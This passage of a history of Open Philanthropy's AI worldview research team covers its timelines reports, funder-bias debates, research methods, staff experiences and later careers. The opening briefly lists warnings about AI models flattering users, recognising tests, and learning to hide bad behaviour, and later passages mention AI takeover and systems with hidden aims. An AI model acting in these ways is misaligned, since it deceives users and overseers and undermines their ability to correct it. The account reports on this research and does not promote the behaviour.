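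Some of her qualitative warnings have held up better than her dates. At the start of the 2026 interview, Wiblin listed concerns she had raised about two and a half years earlier, including models that flatter their users, models that recognise when someone is testing them, and training that teaches a model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. All had since become mainstream research topics. Wiblin added that she had not originated all of them. A friendly interviewer's list is also likely to leave out warnings that proved wrong.

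### Karnofsky's series and the AI Worldviews Contest

Far more people met these ideas through Karnofsky than through the reports. His 2021 series *Most Important Century*, published on his blog Cold Takes, devoted several chapters to forecasting AI that could automate the activities needed to advance science and technology. He estimated a more than 10% chance of something like this by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

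Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes set out the lines of evidence in a table. A survey of AI researchers implied a median forecast of around 2060, and Cotra's framework implied one of around 2055. Such agreement is reassuring only if the sources are independent, and Karnofsky had called Cotra's biological anchors report the largest input to his own view apart from trust in other people. Her error about algorithms carried over into his summary, the most widely read account of the team's work.

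Open Philanthropy also paid outsiders to challenge its beliefs. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for essays on how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043, and on how likely it was to cause a catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one of the two first prizes for arguing that low real interest rates showed that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities. Most of the other four winners also argued that the danger was smaller than Open Philanthropy's staff tended to believe.

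The judges said they didn't endorse every argument they rewarded, and that they had sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The contest is good evidence that the organisation would pay for criticism, but it isn't evidence of whether the criticism changed any grants. It also drew mainly on one side of the debate. Events since 2023 have given more support to the complaint that the reports were complacent than to the complaint that they were alarmist, at least on timelines.

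### A funder's staff and the funder's beliefs

The dates forecast in the reports were too late. The reports examined beliefs that guided Open Philanthropy, so a reader might expect them to give early dates and inflated risks, which would justify the grants already made.

In his 2025 post, Yudkowsky gave a different explanation. He argued that Open Philanthropy's staff were sincere but had arrived at views that would not embarrass them in front of funders and friends. He recalled staff telling him that the Cotra and Carlsmith reports represented the organisation's view and would affect the chances of a grant for his institute, MIRI. Yudkowsky had a stake in this because MIRI was seeking money, but he invited people to prove him wrong with evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the danger had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

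The replies contradicted part of Yudkowsky's account. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, described a 2017 exercise in which eight researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave their median dates for AGI. The median of those dates was 2034, so long timelines were not the general view among effective altruists in Oxford. Another commenter recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra had forecast in her report. Yudkowsky had asked for a grantmaker who had acted on such views, and neither commenter named one.

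One participant thought it was "kinda" a problem that the authors worked for a large funder, but a minor one compared with the benefit of having detailed arguments in public. Cotra had written in 2022 that she felt pressure not to change her mind much, because that would make her earlier work look unreasonable, and pressure to change it, because most of her friends already believed in short timelines. She also doubted that her new dates would change the budget much, because the organisation already wanted to spend more on AI risk and lacked the staff to find and assess good grants. Her point addresses concern about the total amount, but not Yudkowsky's complaint about which groups received it.

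## How the work was done, what it was like and where people went

Cotra's timelines report drew on neuroscience, evolutionary biology and the economics of computer chips. Some staff wrote about how to do research this broad, partly to help outsiders who wanted to try it.

### Advice on method

Luke Muehlhauser gave the fullest advice in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*. He told researchers to tackle the big question directly and reach a numerical best guess, even though much of it would lack proper justification and would change later. He also told them to show rough drafts early to people who had done this kind of work. Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that he had a similar habit of organising his learning around writing and reading only what the writing required.

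Muehlhauser thought the work suited people who could break a vague question into its most important parts. They needed enough mathematics to learn the basics of a subject such as economic growth theory fairly quickly. They also had to stop working on a sub-question when further work was unlikely to change the approximate answer, and not be too attached to the freedom academics have to study whatever seems interesting.

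It is hard to know when to leave a sub-question alone, because researchers have to judge how much an input matters before studying it properly. Cotra, for example, looked only briefly at how fast algorithms improve, and this threw off her forecast. Muehlhauser recommended regular discussion of what to analyse next, but this helps only if someone suspects that the neglected input matters.

He wrote a second guide for people he might pay to write reports, *Features that make a report especially helpful to me* (2022). He wanted the strongest evidence available, but for many of his questions there were only a few kinds, all weak, so he thought reasoning transparency might matter most in most cases. He might want an author he did not know well to note the support for nearly every substantial claim and give explicit probabilities for dozens or even hundreds of them. He also favoured outside reviews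 and calibration training. Appendices and endnotes made up 83% of the words in his own report on animal consciousness.

Reports written to this standard are very long. Muehlhauser counted about 1,185 pages in the five main reports on timelines and growth. He had come to think one-off papers of under 100 pages typically added little to the understanding of AI strategy, because they were too thin to persuade people or support later work. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, at about 90 pages, is just under that length. Muehlhauser learned more from projects that took one to five years of full-time work. One of his examples was Saif Khan's series of papers on the computer chip supply chain. After five papers, Muehlhauser could not tell whether Khan was making real progress on strategy, but by about the eighth, two years in, he could.

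A forum reader replied that Khan's series supported the opposite conclusion. Khan had published short pieces that others could criticise, and wrote the long report only once the larger picture was clear. Muehlhauser agreed that progress could be incremental, but said this almost never worked when different authors built on one another's short papers, because a single author or team carries so much unwritten context from one paper to the next. That is a good reason to keep the same people on a question for years, but a weak reason to hold back the pieces until the whole is ready.

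### How Cotra's report grew

In a January 2021 interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Ajeya Cotra on Worldview Diversification and How Big the Future Could Be* (2021), Cotra recalled that she had planned a fairly simple evaluation of arguments by Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, but complications turned it into a much longer project. The same thing happened with the other timelines reports.

She thought this was partly because the work was new. Researchers who join an established academic field learn what counts as a publishable unit, or "publon", including how big a result and how complete an argument a paper needs. The team had no such convention, so an author could nearly always find more research to do and had no agreed point at which to stop. Cotra did not regret most of the extra work, and she doubted that setting a time limit at the start would solve the problem. But she admitted that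 some digressions took a lot of time and taught her little.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025, she described the standard she used instead. After months of work on a question, she could often anticipate a wide range of intelligent criticisms, from people both more and less worried about AI than she was, and give each a reasonable answer. This standard suits a report meant for sceptical readers, but meeting it doesn't rule out numerical errors in the spreadsheet.

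Cotra said that much of the demand for such depth came from Karnofsky, her manager. He wanted to work out timelines, takeoff speeds and the ways AI might take over, and to have answers to the main objections. She thought that under different leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do this thinking.

### Two accounts of the job

Cotra and Carlsmith have given long and quite different accounts of the job. In 2021 Cotra said that Open Philanthropy was divided into small, thinly staffed teams, so a single person might be working on timelines and another on biosecurity, and colleagues could not easily follow each other's work. People often laboured over reports that hardly anyone read apart from their manager and a few decision-makers, which she thought could be disheartening.

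Four years later she told 80,000 Hours that she had been lonely for almost her entire time there. She was grateful that Karnofsky gave her a lot of attention and argued with her about the substance of her research. But like the head of an academic lab, he took an interest in her project without making it part of a larger one of his own.

Carlsmith's farewell essay is much happier. Before he joined, he had hoped for the chance to sit down and work out what he thought about AI, and he often met people in the field who wished for the same. Open Philanthropy gave him nearly seven years to do that. He felt he'd had an even better version of the philosophical career he had dreamed of as a graduate student, with fewer academic constraints and more room for the personal and literary sides of philosophy.

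Carlsmith had some of that freedom because he wrote most of the essays on his website outside his working hours, though he thanked his employer for tolerating how they detracted from his main job. Muehlhauser's warning about academic freedom better describes the paid work.

One person spent a long time on one question, with a manager and a few readers. The two accounts may differ because this arrangement could suit Carlsmith, who wanted time to think, but wear down Cotra, who said she had "a high need for constantly talking to other people."

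Carlsmith and Cotra also give different impressions of how much the research affected decisions. Carlsmith praised the "direct path from research to concrete impact". Cotra recalled that from 2015 to 2022, most decisions on technical AI safety grants seemed to be based on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. Both could be right if the reports influenced how seriously Open Philanthropy took AI but had much less effect on which technical projects it funded.

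Open Philanthropy also became more guarded, which was a loss for researchers drawn to the job by the promise of open argument. Cotra remembered early plans to publish the reasons for rejecting grant applications, and a blog post that assessed the strengths and weaknesses of its first two programme officers. Open Philanthropy gave up such things well before AI policy became heated in 2023. Some of its opponents then began looking for material to embarrass it. Cotra said it had to take fewer risks in public than the groups it funded, because so many projects depended on its money. Her instinct was to explain more and answer back.

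Carlsmith and Cotra both succeeded in the job and stayed for years. Someone who spent a year on one of the questions the team abandoned in 2019 might describe the job less kindly. Neither of the two was entirely free to speak, either. Carlsmith showed his essay to the communications staff at both his old and new employers, and Cotra was still at Open Philanthropy when she recorded the second interview. Even so, she said that if she were starting again, she would probably apply to an AI safety research group instead.

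### Where people went

Cotra moved into grantmaking almost by accident. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding. Cotra, who had worked there for more than six years without leading a grant, made about 50 in six weeks.

In late 2023 she took over the technical AI safety grants, which had no leader because everyone who had worked on them had left. She wanted to be able to explain how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, much as she could defend a claim in one of her reports. The main result was a call for harder and more realistic tests of AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants. She admitted that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, by putting less effort into each.

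Karnofsky left at about the time Cotra took on this role. The remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI. Cotra wrote them a long memo in favour of her approach, hoping they would argue with her about it, but although they were sceptical, they simply let her try it. She also found it hard to delegate, because editing other people's drafts until she was satisfied often took longer than writing them herself. After a four-month break that began in September 2024, she returned to advise Emily Oehlsen, the new head of the catastrophic-risks division. This suited Cotra much better, because Oehlsen needed the answers for her own decisions.

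Cotra nevertheless left for METR, which measures how close AI systems are to dangerous abilities such as speeding up their own development. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) lists her among its staff that August.

In early 2025, Davidson left for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. That summer, Finnveden went to Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they have hidden aims. Carlsmith, who gives both dates, notes that they took unfinished work with them. Forethought published the report on AI-enabled coups, although much of the early thinking happened at Open Philanthropy. Finnveden published some of his work on honesty towards AI systems and on making deals with misaligned ones after he moved.

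Beckstead, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had all led or supported the team. Beckstead left in 2021 to run FTX's Future Fund. He resigned with its staff when FTX collapsed, and later co-founded the Secure AI Project, a policy group. Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, in early 2025. Muehlhauser stayed and leads the AI governance and policy team, which gave out more than $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*.

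Three of the four principal writers went to small research organisations much like those Open Philanthropy funds, and the fourth, Carlsmith, followed Karnofsky to Anthropic. None of the four took a university post.

### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he would help design Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants the model to have. He thought this might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. The job matched his background in philosophy, and after years of writing about AI companies from the outside, he wanted to see how his ideas on alignment would fare in practice.

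Carlsmith began with an objection to the work, which he gave some weight. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions. If so, improving the instructions does little good. A rule against taking over the world is easy to write, but it is hard to build an AI that follows it. Still, he thought that a model could also cause a catastrophe while following a badly written document, and that many cases would fall between plain obedience and open defiance. The document might also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

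Carlsmith also considered whether people worried about AI should work for a company that builds it, since Anthropic may speed up the race it warns about. He thought the company probably did more good than harm, because it could study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, share the evidence and support regulation. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he also thought a person could do good inside a harmful institution.

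Some of Carlsmith's colleagues in AI safety would rather restrain AI development from outside AI companies. He supported restraint too, but argued that the extra time would be of little use unless somebody learned how to make advanced AI safe. He had a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

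He took more precautions to protect his independence. Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely on everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear he spoke only for himself. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see his Anthropic shares lose value. He recognised that social pressure could also shift his views towards those of his colleagues.

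Carlsmith was unusually blunt about his new employer's business. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

One critic in the forum comments thought the essay read like a complete case against taking the job. The critic said Carlsmith had strained to justify taking it and had ignored the obvious alternative of opposing the AI companies by working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with the critic about how strong the objections were.

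Carlsmith had explained why he did not think restraint was always best pursued from outside, so the critic was wrong to say he had ignored the alternative. But Carlsmith also wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and he declined to give the details. Readers can therefore follow his argument that working at Anthropic is acceptable, but they can't check whether it was his best option. He may have had good personal reasons for keeping the details private, but his old team would have wanted them in a report.

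### Similar work in 2026

Most of the jobs closest to the old one are now outside the grantmaker. Forethought works on many of the same broad questions. METR and Redwood have a narrower focus but allow more depth, which was part of their appeal to Cotra. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) records several recent hires, including researchers from leading doctoral programmes. Research fellows at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, have considerable freedom to choose their projects and also supervise junior researchers, according to GovAI's *Research Fellow*.

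Coefficient Giving has advertised work on questions that would have suited the old team. One of its June 2026 posts was for research on physical technologies that AI might unlock, such as nanotechnology and self-replicating machines. The researcher would study when each might arrive, what could delay it and what its effects would be. Another post was for research on how a group of funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on preparing for a world with transformative AI.

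The working conditions, though, would be quite different. Coefficient Giving warned that the jobs might not suit people who like to "take a question and go away for a year", or who would rather build a public portfolio than inform decision-makers privately. It asked for people who could reach imperfect answers quickly and would not mind dropping a project they had worked hard on. Cotra might have welcomed the closer connection to decisions, but Carlsmith's seven years would be hard to repeat in these jobs.

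The pay was $280,000 for a research officer in San Francisco or Washington and up to $416,000 for a research director, compared with about $144,000 for the more junior research fellowship in 2023. Even at these salaries, Coefficient Giving called hiring "genuinely difficult" and said some rounds had produced fewer hires than it wanted.

Coefficient Giving also sought generalists for other work in 2026. It held a hiring round, now closed, for grantmakers and senior generalists in AI and biosecurity, and described people, rather than money, as its biggest constraint. It also advertised global health research fellowships with a May deadline. The fellows would do desk research, interview experts and estimate cost-effectiveness, which would be familiar to anyone from the old team, but the aim was to choose and launch new health programmes. By autumn, it was also inviting founders to start new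 AI safety organisations through a scheme called Project Tailwind.
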